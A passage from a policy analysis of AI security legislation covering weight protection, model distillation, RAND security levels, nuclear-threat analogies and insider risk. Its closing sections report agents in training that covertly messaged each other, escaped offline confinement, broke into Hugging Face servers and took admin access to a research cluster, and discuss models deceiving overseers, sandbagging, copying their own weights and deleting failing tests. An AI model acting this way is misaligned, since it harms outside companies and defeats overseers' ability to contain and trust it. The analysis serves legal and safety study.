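The bill's technical definitions also had gaps. A data centre at the threshold capacity of 10^20 operations per second could, at full theoretical speed, perform the 10^26 operations needed to train a covered model in under 12 days. But the bill did not specify how precise those operations had to be. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so the threshold could mean about 100,000 chips or about 50,000, depending on how the owner counted. The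 bill defined chips using export-control categories, which saved the drafters work and let the definition change along with the export rules. However, one of those categories also includes irrelevant hardware, such as radiation-hardened circuits of the kind used in satellites.

A larger problem was that a covered model had to be "accessible to users in the United States". A model still in training or internal testing may have no users except staff, so its developer could have argued that the cybersecurity standards did not yet apply. The phrase "other sensitive information" was undefined, but it could have let officials extend the standards to training code and algorithmic secrets.

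### Capability copied through the public interface

A rival can copy much of what a model can do without direct access to any of the assets above. It can distil the model without permission by sending millions of questions through the interface paying customers use and training its own model on the answers. Collecting 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. No weights leave the developer's systems, so neither SB 53's duty on weights nor the FRONTIER Act's applies.

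The practice is apparently common enough to worry Congress. A congressional report of November 2026, covered in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, cites federal investigations that found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would treat this as a "model extraction attack", which means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The definition also requires the attacker to get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms of service that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, their focus on particular abilities, coordination between several accounts,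 or a match with another model's development schedule.

The bill would penalize only attackers. The State Department would publish a list of them, the Commerce Department would consider them for export restrictions, and the President could freeze their assets. The developer would have no duty to prevent the copying. It could voluntarily share information with the government. The Commerce Department would publish best practices within 210 days.

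The definition refers to "such querying" without having mentioned any querying, so it is unclear whether breaking in and copying the weights would also count as an extraction attack. The bill defines countries of concern, but it also counts any foreign person who conducts an extraction attack as an "entity of concern". A British start-up that trained a small model on an American chatbot's answers, in breach of the terms of service, would therefore qualify for the same list as a Chinese state laboratory.

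Copying a model by systematically querying it can cause a loss similar to the theft of a slightly weaker model. It is hard to prevent because the interface used for copying is also the product, and one query from a copier looks much like one from a student. A strict duty to prevent copying would push developers to collect more identity data and monitor customers more closely, and it might lead them to cut off legitimate researchers. A modest duty to verify large accounts and look for coordinated querying would catch the clumsier operations without an unreasonable burden. This duty belongs in a separate clause from the duty to secure weights, because encrypting files and guarding buildings do not stop a customer with a valid password from querying the model. An amendment submitted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June makes this separation, listing the "extraction or copying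 of model weights, parameters, or other nonpublic model information" as one vulnerability and systematic querying as another.

The separation is imperfect. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary API queries costing less than $20 to reconstruct the final layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation. They recovered only a small part of each model, but that part consisted of real weights.

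### Following the data or grading the loss

A law that goes beyond weights needs a method for deciding which machines matter. Two older regimes have tried opposite ones.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card payments, bases its scope on where card data is. A business starts by finding every place where it stores, processes or transmits card numbers, and all systems in those places are in scope. So is any system that connects to one of them or could affect its security, such as a password server or an administrator's laptop. A business can shrink the scope by dividing its network so that other machines cannot reach the card systems. If it doesn't, its whole network is in scope, including computers that have nothing to do with payments.

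The method suits model weights fairly well, because they too are easy to recognise and have to stay secret. But it gives businesses a strong financial reason to draw the boundary tightly, and a mistake there can defeat the other protections. Target, an American retailer, passed a payment-card assessment in September 2013. Weeks later, intruders used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter its network, moved on to the payment terminals and took about 40 million card numbers. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded in 2014 that Target appeared not to have properly isolated its most sensitive systems. The standard's method correctly implied that a connected contractor mattered, but a paper assessment did not prevent the connection.

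Card businesses can also reduce the number of systems in scope by replacing stored card numbers with meaningless substitutes, because systems that hold only the substitutes can fall outside the rules. AI developers cannot do the same with model weights, since the chips running a model need the real weights to answer every query.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes security standards for the power grid, classifies computer systems by how much their loss would affect the grid. Its standards cover a computer if its failure or misuse could disrupt the grid within 15 minutes. The owner places each system in a high, medium or low category, and higher categories have stricter requirements. For example, a control system that could affect 1,500 megawatts of generation at one plant is generally in the medium category.

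Early versions left more to the companies' judgement. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer reported that only 29% of companies that owned or operated power plants had identified even one critical asset. NERC later replaced the companies' own methods with fixed criteria such as the 1,500-megawatt threshold. However, an owner can stay under a fixed threshold by dividing its control systems. A single system that controls two 800-megawatt units exceeds the threshold, but if each unit has its own system, neither system does. Separate systems limit the damage from a single failure, but they do much less against an intruder who can break into both in the same way.

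Grading assets by the effect of losing them would let an AI law cover algorithmic secrets and training data without treating every laptop alike. But power grid rules measure loss by power cuts, and stealing model weights causes no outage because the developer's own copy keeps working. An AI law would have to grade each asset by the harm that could follow, over months instead of minutes, if someone else obtained or altered it. It would also have to ignore the number of copies, because a thief who takes one of 200 copies has the whole model, whereas a grid that loses one of 200 generators loses only a small part of its power.

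The two methods can work together. One regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch, for developers that sell to the federal government, has high, medium and low tiers based on the sensitivity of data and the impact of a failure. Under an AI law, grades could determine which information needs protection, and tracing that information through the network would then identify the machines that need it too. Regulators would have to set the grades, given what power companies did when they could set their own.

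### A lab with two clouds and a contractor

Suppose a lab trains a model with a trillion weights in one cloud company's data centres and serves customers from another's. Each copy of the model takes up two terabytes. A server with eight chips that have 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold only about 1.5 terabytes, so each copy needs two servers. If the lab runs 200 copies, its weights are on 400 servers and 3,200 chips at the second company, in addition to the checkpoints at the first. The lab also hires a testing firm, whose staff connect from their own laptops to test the lab's next, unreleased model. They can send the model prompts and read its logs but cannot download its weights.

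| Asset | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Payment-card method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at both cloud companies | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The servers, chips and buildings that hold them | Not named | Covered | Covered |
| Training code and data on separate servers | Not covered | Only a recital names them | Covered if those servers can reach the weights |
| The cloud companies' administration tools and laptops | Not named | Unclear | Covered if they can affect the servers |
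| The testing firm's laptops | Not named | Unclear | Covered |
| Customers' phones and computers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Where the FRONTIER Act column reads "not named", the lab can choose whether its framework covers the item. A careful lab would describe the servers and the contractor's access, but a careless one could write about encryption and leave out both, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements ruled that out.

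Only the lab owes the duty under the FRONTIER Act and Article 55, because neither the cloud companies nor the testing firm developed the model. The lab cannot post its own guards in another company's data centre, so it has to secure the "physical infrastructure" by contract, which is easier for a large lab with a choice of suppliers than for a small one. The payment-card standard explicitly requires a business to have written agreements with service providers that could affect its card data, and to monitor whether they comply. S.5616 would have placed direct duties on both cloud companies, but only to identify foreign customers and report large data centres. Liability law governs whether a cloud company should pay for a theft from its servers.

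If the lab stores encrypted checkpoints at the first company and keeps the keys elsewhere, the payment-card method may let that storage drop out of scope, because the company can't read the files. The training servers are still in scope, since chips generally have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor while they work, so the lab doesn't have to trust the cloud company's staff as much.

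A definition based on weights leaves out the testing firm's laptops because they hold no weights, yet an intruder who controlled one would already be inside the test environment. The firm's own mistakes matter too. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Nobody stole any weights, and the fault lay in a network connection, which a list of protected files would not have included.

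H.R. 8283 also leaves some doubt about whether the same lab's model is closed-source. The bill defines a closed-source model partly by technical information, such as weights, that its owner has not "willingly shared with third parties", and this lab willingly shared its weights with two cloud companies. A court would probably still treat the model as closed, because another part of the definition allows a third party to host the model with the owner's authorisation. But most labs rent at least some of their computing and could face the same doubt, which the drafters could easily have prevented with an exception for suppliers.

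The payment-card method gives the most sensible boundary of the three for a law on frontier AI, provided it starts from model weights and a short list of other sensitive files. It would be expensive for a lab where thousands of researchers can reach the training cluster from their laptops. The lab could reduce that cost by giving fewer people access, which is partly the aim.

### Weights that anyone can download

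Keeping a model's weights secret is no longer possible once the developer has published them. The security measures in the EU's Code of Practice therefore apply to a model only until its developer makes the weights publicly available or securely deletes them. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already downloadable, on the reasoning that a thief would gain nothing. This exemption is sensible in principle, but "less capable" is hard to apply to models with uneven abilities. A closed model may be worse than the best open one at most tasks and still contain more knowledge about making pathogens.

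Some security duties remain useful for an open-weight model. Keeping the weights secret before release lets the developer cancel the release if testing uncovers a danger. After release, integrity matters because users need to know that the file they download is the one the developer published. The developer can help by signing the file cryptographically and protecting the account that distributes it. The developer's training data and unreleased models need the same protection as any other developer's.

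The FRONTIER Act's incident rules are poorly suited to published weights. The bill's duty to secure weights applies only to nonpublic weights, but its definition of a critical safety incident covers unauthorised modification of any frontier model's weights. If a developer publishes a model under a licence that forbids removing its safeguards, and a hobbyist removes them, the modification is unauthorised. On a literal reading, the developer would have to report it within 72 hours, which could mean a report every day for a popular model.

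When a firm adapts an open model, the security required for the new weights should depend on how much the secret changes add to the public base. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main proprietary model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Yeni Şafak reports. The base is public, but Anysphere's modified weights are presumably secret. If a model of this kind exceeded the compute threshold, its modified weights would count as nonpublic weights of a frontier model, and a large developer would have to protect them even though a thief could download most of the same ability for free.

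If the duty ends at publication, a lab that finds security too expensive could also escape it by publishing its weights, which would make the model available to everyone rather than to a single thief. Supporters of open models can fairly reply that publication also gives the model to defenders and researchers, whereas theft gives the thief an advantage over them. Still, a law that treats the theft of a model as a possible catastrophe should not leave its release entirely to the developer. The FRONTIER Act at least addresses release, since its definition of a substantial modification includes a release of weights that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

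Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues against relying on secrecy at all. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and users increasingly published adapters and fine-tuned versions. Gomes expects that restricting open models would push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored tools, and would leave poorer countries dependent on a few suppliers. He also cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to undermine a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Keeping weights secret would not have stopped them, because they worked through the company's own service.

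That experiment is good evidence that a model's safeguards need protection separately from its weights. It is weaker evidence against guarding the weights, since a company can monitor or withdraw a fine-tuning service but cannot recall a stolen file. Gomes proposes instead to move control into the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and limiting large workloads that lack such proof. This could constrain someone who runs a published model at large scale, but it would do little about smaller models on ordinary computers. He also acknowledges that the older chips already in use are an obstacle.

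Congress can also control who uses published weights. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced by Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota in October 2026, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Here the protected asset is the government's own computers rather than the model.

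## Which outside attackers the developer must be able to stop

A lab that encrypts its model weights and enforces strong passwords is fairly safe from an amateur hacker but not from a foreign intelligence service. A duty to "secure" weights therefore means little until somebody specifies which attackers the developer must be able to stop. If neither the legislature nor a regulator does so, the developer decides, or a court decides after a theft, already knowing how the thief got in.

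### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report on preventing the theft of model weights (2024) sorts attacks into five categories by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of stealing weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins.

| Level | Resources behind one attack | Typical attackers | A measure added at this level |
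|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and skilled hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | One security specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, not on local devices |
| SL3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying |
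| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

A law that required developers to stop "states" would still be vague, because states appear at both SL4 and SL5, and the budgets for those levels differ by a factor of 100. Budgets can also be misleading, because a flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find, but an agency that has already found one can use it against a lab for very little extra.

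A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacks its level covers, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. Suppose a lab's defences stop any single attempt 95% of the time, and 20 groups each make one independent attempt in a year. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the lab would probably have its weights stolen that year. A statute that borrows these levels should specify whether "likely" means stopping a single attack or every attack in a year.

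In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The scale also covers only the theft of weights. A law that requires protection against "unauthorized modification" as well, as California's does, would need to address tampering separately. A later RAND report defines five similar levels for algorithmic secrets.

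### What developers disclose about their own level

Public information about which level each lab meets is poor. Mitch and colleagues report that the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on several security standards, including RAND's levels, which makes the companies hard to compare. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, offers a personal estimate because the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though less and less often. A lab that allows this does not meet RAND's SL2 benchmark.

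Anthropic was more specific in May 2025, when it adopted stronger safeguards for its most capable model. It aimed to stop most non-state attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. It excluded state operations aimed specifically at the company and "sophisticated insiders", such as employees who could access the systems that process the weights. This was roughly equivalent to SL3 without the protection against the most dangerous employees.

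The most ambitious recent document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), is a plan that sets out 43 security controls and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because labs have to plan those years ahead. A statute that required SL5 in 2027 would therefore require it earlier than even SL5's supporters expect labs to reach it.

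### How legal texts describe the attacker

The EU's Code of Practice requires each signatory to write a "Security Goal" listing the attackers its defences should stop. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, explains that the goal must cover at least non-state outsiders and insiders, including a model that copies its own weights. Apart from the inclusion of such a model, this minimum is close to SL3.

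The minimum does not include states, but the goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", taking into account what the developer's models can do now and may do later. A developer whose model could help design a biological weapon would struggle to argue that it expects no interest from foreign governments. The developer first judges which attackers to expect, but the European Commission, which has had enforcement powers since August 2026, could challenge that judgement.

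California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures weights against "internal or external parties". This phrase covers every possible thief but doesn't specify how capable a thief the developer must prepare for. The developer must then follow its own framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives it a reason to promise little, since a promise to stop amateurs is easier to keep than one to stop foreign intelligence services. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also specifies no attacker, and would create a similar incentive unless the Under Secretary set a minimum.

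Mitch and colleagues propose a more ambitious target in their SAFE-AI plan, which includes "nation-state threat actor protection goals". A regulator could turn such a goal into a rule requiring labs to prevent sophisticated states from stealing their weights. Read strictly, that rule would require SL5 or better, and a lab would violate it if any such state succeeded. It would be fairer to require defences *designed* to stop a specified kind of attack, because a regulator could test those defences before a theft and a lab could comply with the rule.

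### The dispute over SB 1047

California's legislature did once specify a strong attacker. SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, would have required reasonable cybersecurity protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model". Those risks included "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded groups, many of them working for national governments, that enter a network and stay there for a long time.

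Critics said the bill made private companies answer for the acts of foreign governments. No lab can guarantee that it will keep out a determined intelligence service, so critics feared that any successful theft would put the developer in breach. Defenders replied that the bill required developers to have appropriate protections, and that a developer who had them would not be in breach if a state stole the weights anyway.

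The defenders had the better reading of the text, since words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" would be pointless in a guarantee. But the critics were right that the standard was uncertain. What is appropriate depends on the risk, and the bill was concerned with models that could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. For a model that dangerous, a court might decide that only security close to SL5 was appropriate. RAND's experts could not agree on what that would take, so even a conscientious developer would have had trouble knowing in advance whether it complied.

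Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't mention advanced persistent threats. A better fix would have been to keep the requirement to defend against such attackers and list measures that would count as sufficient.

### The attack that a nuclear plant must withstand

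American nuclear regulation describes the attacker in much more detail. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its first "design basis threat", a description of the attack that a plant's security must be able to defeat. It added vehicle bombs in 1994, after an intrusion at a plant and the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, and expanded the description again after the September 2001 attacks.

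The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, starts with attackers who have military training, are willing to die, and know which equipment to target. They may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many, with automatic weapons, explosives, and help from inside the plant. The list also includes bombs on land vehicles and boats, an internal threat, and a cyber attack, which the rule mentions without any detail.

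The public rule leaves out the number of attackers, the size of the bombs and the exact weapons. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which explains that year's revision of the rule, those details are in restricted guidance documents. The NRC can update the guidance as threats change without amending the rule, as long as the updates fit the rule's wording. Some commenters called this secret rulemaking. The NRC answered that the guidance was not legally binding and that the public could comment on the number of attackers without seeing it.

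An AI law could use the same arrangement, publishing a description of the attacker but restricting the details. If the law published everything a developer must be able to stop, attackers could work out what the developer does not have to stop. But developers would need staff with clearance to read the details, and large companies could arrange this more easily than small ones.

The NRC's staff studied hundreds of terrorist attacks to estimate the size of the attacking force. The NRC set the upper limit at what "a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend" against. For example, guards cannot legally own anti-aircraft missiles, so the rule doesn't require a plant to shoot down planes. Some commenters suspected that the real limit was cost. The NRC denied this, and a court had already barred it from considering cost when deciding what protection is adequate.

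### The exclusion for enemies of the state

A separate rule, the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), excuses reactor owners from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". Regulators adopted it when people feared that Cuba might attack plants in Florida. A federal appeals court upheld it in 1968. The court accepted that a company could not build a reactor to withstand a modern arsenal and that the whole nation shared the risk of enemy attack. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats the exclusion in part 53, a newer set of licensing rules.

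The exclusion for enemies of the state depends on who attacks, while the design basis threat depends on what the attackers can do. In 1994 the nuclear industry argued that the exclusion freed plants from having to stop vehicle bombs. The NRC disagreed, because a plant can build a vehicle barrier but can't defend itself against missiles. In 2007 it again refused to exempt an attack merely because the attackers might count as enemies of the state.

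The hardest case was a hijacked airliner. About 820 of the 919 comments on the 2007 rule supported steel shields around reactors or similar barriers. The NRC left air attacks out of the design basis threat and assigned responsibility for stopping them to the military and other federal agencies. Plant owners still had to prepare to limit the damage, for example by keeping the reactor core cool after a large fire.

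A federal appeals court upheld this division in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (9th Cir. 2009). The majority reasoned that guards can fight attackers who arrive by truck, but can't fight attackers who have already crashed a plane into the plant. Judge Sidney Thomas accepted the private-force test but dissented on air attacks. He pointed out that the NRC relied on its own reassuring studies, while every study available in the case record suggested that some plants might not survive an airliner's impact.

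Several commenters asked for a clear boundary between the owner's responsibilities and the government's, and the NRC replied that such a boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". Leaving the boundary unclear may encourage cooperation, but it also makes it harder to tell whether either side has failed to meet its responsibilities. If Congress excuses AI developers from stopping some attacks, it should say which agency has to stop them.

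### Whether the division works for AI

The nuclear exclusion makes sense partly because an enemy attack on a reactor is an act of war. The government watches the airspace and can threaten retaliation. A state that steals model weights commits espionage on a private network that no American agency patrols, and it tries to leave no trace. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years. Excusing developers from defending against states would therefore often leave nobody to defend the weights against them.

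Theft is also a smaller problem at power reactors than at AI labs. The NRC does not require power plants to defend against the theft of spent fuel, because the fuel is bulky, hot and highly radioactive. It also exempted one plant from several anti-theft rules for fuel that contained plutonium, partly because each assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. A two-terabyte copy of a model's weights, by contrast, fits in a thief's pocket. A better comparison for an AI lab is a fuel plant that holds material usable in a nuclear weapon, because such a plant must defend against theft as well as sabotage.

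An exclusion based on identity would also excuse carelessness. Suppose hackers working for a foreign government enter a lab with a stolen password because the lab never turned on multifactor authentication. An amateur could have done the same, but the lab would have had no duty to stop the government's hackers. After any theft, the lab would want to blame a foreign government, and the evidence might take months to gather or remain classified. A test based on the attacker's capability avoids these problems because it depends on how difficult the attack was rather than who ordered it.

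Even the capability test needs adjusting for AI developers. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the NRC could limit the design basis threat to attackers whom guards can actively engage, and did not have to consider passive barriers against anyone else. AI developers mostly rely on passive defences, such as encryption and isolated networks, and American law generally forbids them to break into an attacker's computers in return. A test based on active engagement could therefore exclude attacks that they are able to stop.

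The nuclear model is still right that a private company cannot match a major intelligence service alone. RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government share intelligence with labs, test their defences and help vet their staff.

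A reasonable law would require developers to withstand attacks up to a specified level of capability, regardless of who was behind them. SL3 is a sensible starting point, with SL4 required by a fixed date for the most dangerous models. Above the required level, the government would share responsibility for preventing attacks, but the developer would still have to detect intrusions and limit the damage. Nuclear plant owners have a similar duty to prepare for an airliner crash.

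The level would need regular review, just as the NRC has reviewed threats to nuclear plants since 1979. Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more dangerous, so ten professionals with $1 million may soon be able to do what used to take 100 people and $10 million. Measures that met SL3 in 2024 may therefore not stop the same criminals in 2028.

### Employees and contractors who help

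An outside attacker with an insider's help may not need to break in. RAND lists bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired among the possible methods. Its SL2 benchmark doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND adds them at SL3, alongside crime syndicates, because defending against either costs about the same. A law that set SL2 as its minimum would therefore not require developers to prevent many of the easiest thefts.

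An insider can steal files without breaking into a system, as the case of Linwei Ding shows. Ding, a former Google engineer, was charged with stealing files on AI chips. According to the indictment, he copied information into a notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Because he had permission to see the files but not to take them, a statute that covered only unauthorised *access* would miss a theft like this. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would cover the same conduct if the files were model weights, because both refer to unauthorised transfer.

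RAND's experts disagreed about how far a lab should limit the number of people who can access the weights. Some thought a lab could not be secure unless it reduced the number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers run experiments without being able to copy the weights would reduce the conflict, because more people could then work with a model safely.

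Contractors make it harder to say who is an insider. The NRC requires plants to prepare for employees who actively help attackers, and in 2007 it removed wording that had suggested there would be only one. But it treats a corrupt police officer or National Guard member at a plant as an external attacker, because they are not part of the owner's workforce and the NRC has no authority over them. This classification has limited practical effect because the plant doesn't give them unescorted access to its protected area.

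The same approach would work badly for an AI lab. A cloud company's administrator may control the servers that hold the lab's model weights, and an outside tester may have an account on its internal network. If the law classified these people by employer, a lab could meet its duty to guard against insiders by vetting only its own staff. The law should count anyone given access by the lab or its suppliers as an insider, and require the lab to limit and monitor that access.

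## How the law treats the AI system itself as a threat

Like an employee, an AI agent works inside the developer's network with access that staff gave it. But a lab can't run a background check on a model, and no court can fine or imprison one. Legislators have therefore had to write new definitions for AI-originated threats, meaning harmful or unauthorised actions by the AI system itself. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case for testing those definitions.

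### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to training runs in May and June. OpenAI had meant many of the agents in those runs to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal server and to get online. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a server outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. Staff rebuilt the server, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

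Each task required an agent to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Stuck agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but none of this improved their scores.

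Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and published a report (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. In its first public statement and later updates, OpenAI (2026) said that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, also took part.

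### Laws written for human intruders

The main American statute on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a series of crimes. But a model is not a person in law, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in, so the intrusion may not have involved any crime, even though it was serious.

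Intent would be hard to establish even if the law treated the model as the intruder. OpenAI's agents write out their reasoning as they work, and during the attack on Hugging Face one of them described it as "arguably unauthorized". The same note in an employee's diary would be strong evidence that he knew he was breaking the rules, but a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of anything like intent because it doesn't always reflect the computation that produces the model's behaviour.

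The line between authorised and unauthorised access is also unclear. OpenAI gave its agents access to the internal server so that they could install software, but the agents also used it to exchange messages. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to use part of a computer doesn't violate the statute merely by using that part for an improper purpose. If the same rule applied to agents, it would probably excuse the first messages but not the later break-ins.

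Newer laws can have the same problem. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure weights against "internal or external parties". "Party" ordinarily means a person or an organisation, so a developer could argue that the phrase does not cover a model that copies its own weights.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk to include conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This removes the need for a human offender but not the need for intent, because murder differs from lesser killings mostly in the killer's state of mind. A court would have to imagine a human in the model's place and decide what that human was thinking. Both texts list cyberattacks separately, which avoids this problem for the most likely kind of case.

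The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran dated June 2026, relies on observable conduct instead. It would require developers to report "behavior expressing that the model is attempting" to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access. The word "attempting" still implies a purpose, but an engineer can find the behaviour in a log.

### How the definitions compare

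The table shows how six texts treat actions by the model itself.

| Text | Must harm occur? | Does an attempt count? | Are tests exempt? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes for loss of control, no for deception | Probably, for deception | Only for deception | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No | Probably, for deception | Only for deception | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
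| Latta amendment | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Not for the security duty | Yes, defences must anticipate it | No | Yes, if the AI Act covers the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | For one of four kinds of incident | Sometimes | Yes | Doubtful |

### Loss of control

Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, has no such condition, but it doesn't define loss of control. A regulator could take the phrase to mean that a model has left the environment its developer confined it to. A developer could reply that it keeps control as long as it can switch the model off. The July incident would be a loss of control under the first reading, because the agents left their test environment, but not under the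 second, because OpenAI stopped them once it noticed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions, subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining access to its own weights, all without authorisation.

This definition is too broad because it arguably covers familiar faults, such as a coding agent pursuing an unintended goal when it deletes a failing test to make its program appear to work. It is also too narrow because an agent can do a great deal of damage while pursuing exactly the goal its operator set, as OpenAI's agents were when they looked for the hidden answers.

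Defining loss of control by what people can still do is more practical. The EU's Code of Practice describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Rep. Bob Latta offered in June, has a similar clause covering AI that could substantially reduce the ability of a developer, an auditor or a government agency to monitor, contain or disable it. An engineer can check this by ordering the system to stop and seeing whether it does, without having to infer its goals.

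The rest of Latta's wording would be too broad for a law that imposes a duty. It covers even the "potential" for such a loss, including during training and testing, and almost any advanced agent has some potential to evade its monitors. This breadth does little harm in the amendment, which imposes no security duty. It gives companies an optional defence under antitrust law when they share information about AI risks or, after notifying the government, agree to delay a model. If Congress copied the same words into a reporting law, developers might have to report every model they trained.

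### Deception and concealment

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have nearly identical clauses on deception. LawAI, a legal research group, describes the reporting rules in the FRONTIER Act's predecessor as similar to California's. Both clauses require a developer to report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Neither clause applies to a model that deceives only a customer or a cloud company. The AI Incident Reporting Act is broader because it covers deception of "evaluators or operators".

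The clauses in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exempt behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". The exemption makes sense when a researcher sets up a situation that rewards lying and the model lies. But it would not cover a model that deliberately did badly on a test of its knowledge of biological weapons, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception.

The AI Kill Switch Act handles the same case badly. It covers a system's concealment of a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, except during structured testing. A model is most likely to conceal a dangerous capability when someone is testing for it, so the exemption excludes most of the concealment the clause was meant to cover.

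### A model that copies its own weights

Under the FRONTIER Act, a failed attempt to exfiltrate weights is a weight-related incident only if it involved unauthorised access to the weights or a change to them. The AI Incident Reporting Act also covers behaviour suggesting that a model is "autonomously attempting to exfiltrate model weights". The clause ends by referring to the unauthorised transfer of weights "outside of a testing environment", which could describe either where the weights are going or where the attempt takes place. A model that tried to send its weights out of a test would trigger a report under the first reading but not the second, although a test is where a careful developer would hope to discover the problem. Changing "outside of" to "out of" would remove the ambiguity.

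The EU's Code of Practice counts the AI model itself among the insiders to guard against, so the ordinary security plan covers it. A developer has to isolate the environments in which models run code as well as vet its employees. The American texts mostly deal with the model through incident reports, after it has acted.

### Models that only the developer uses

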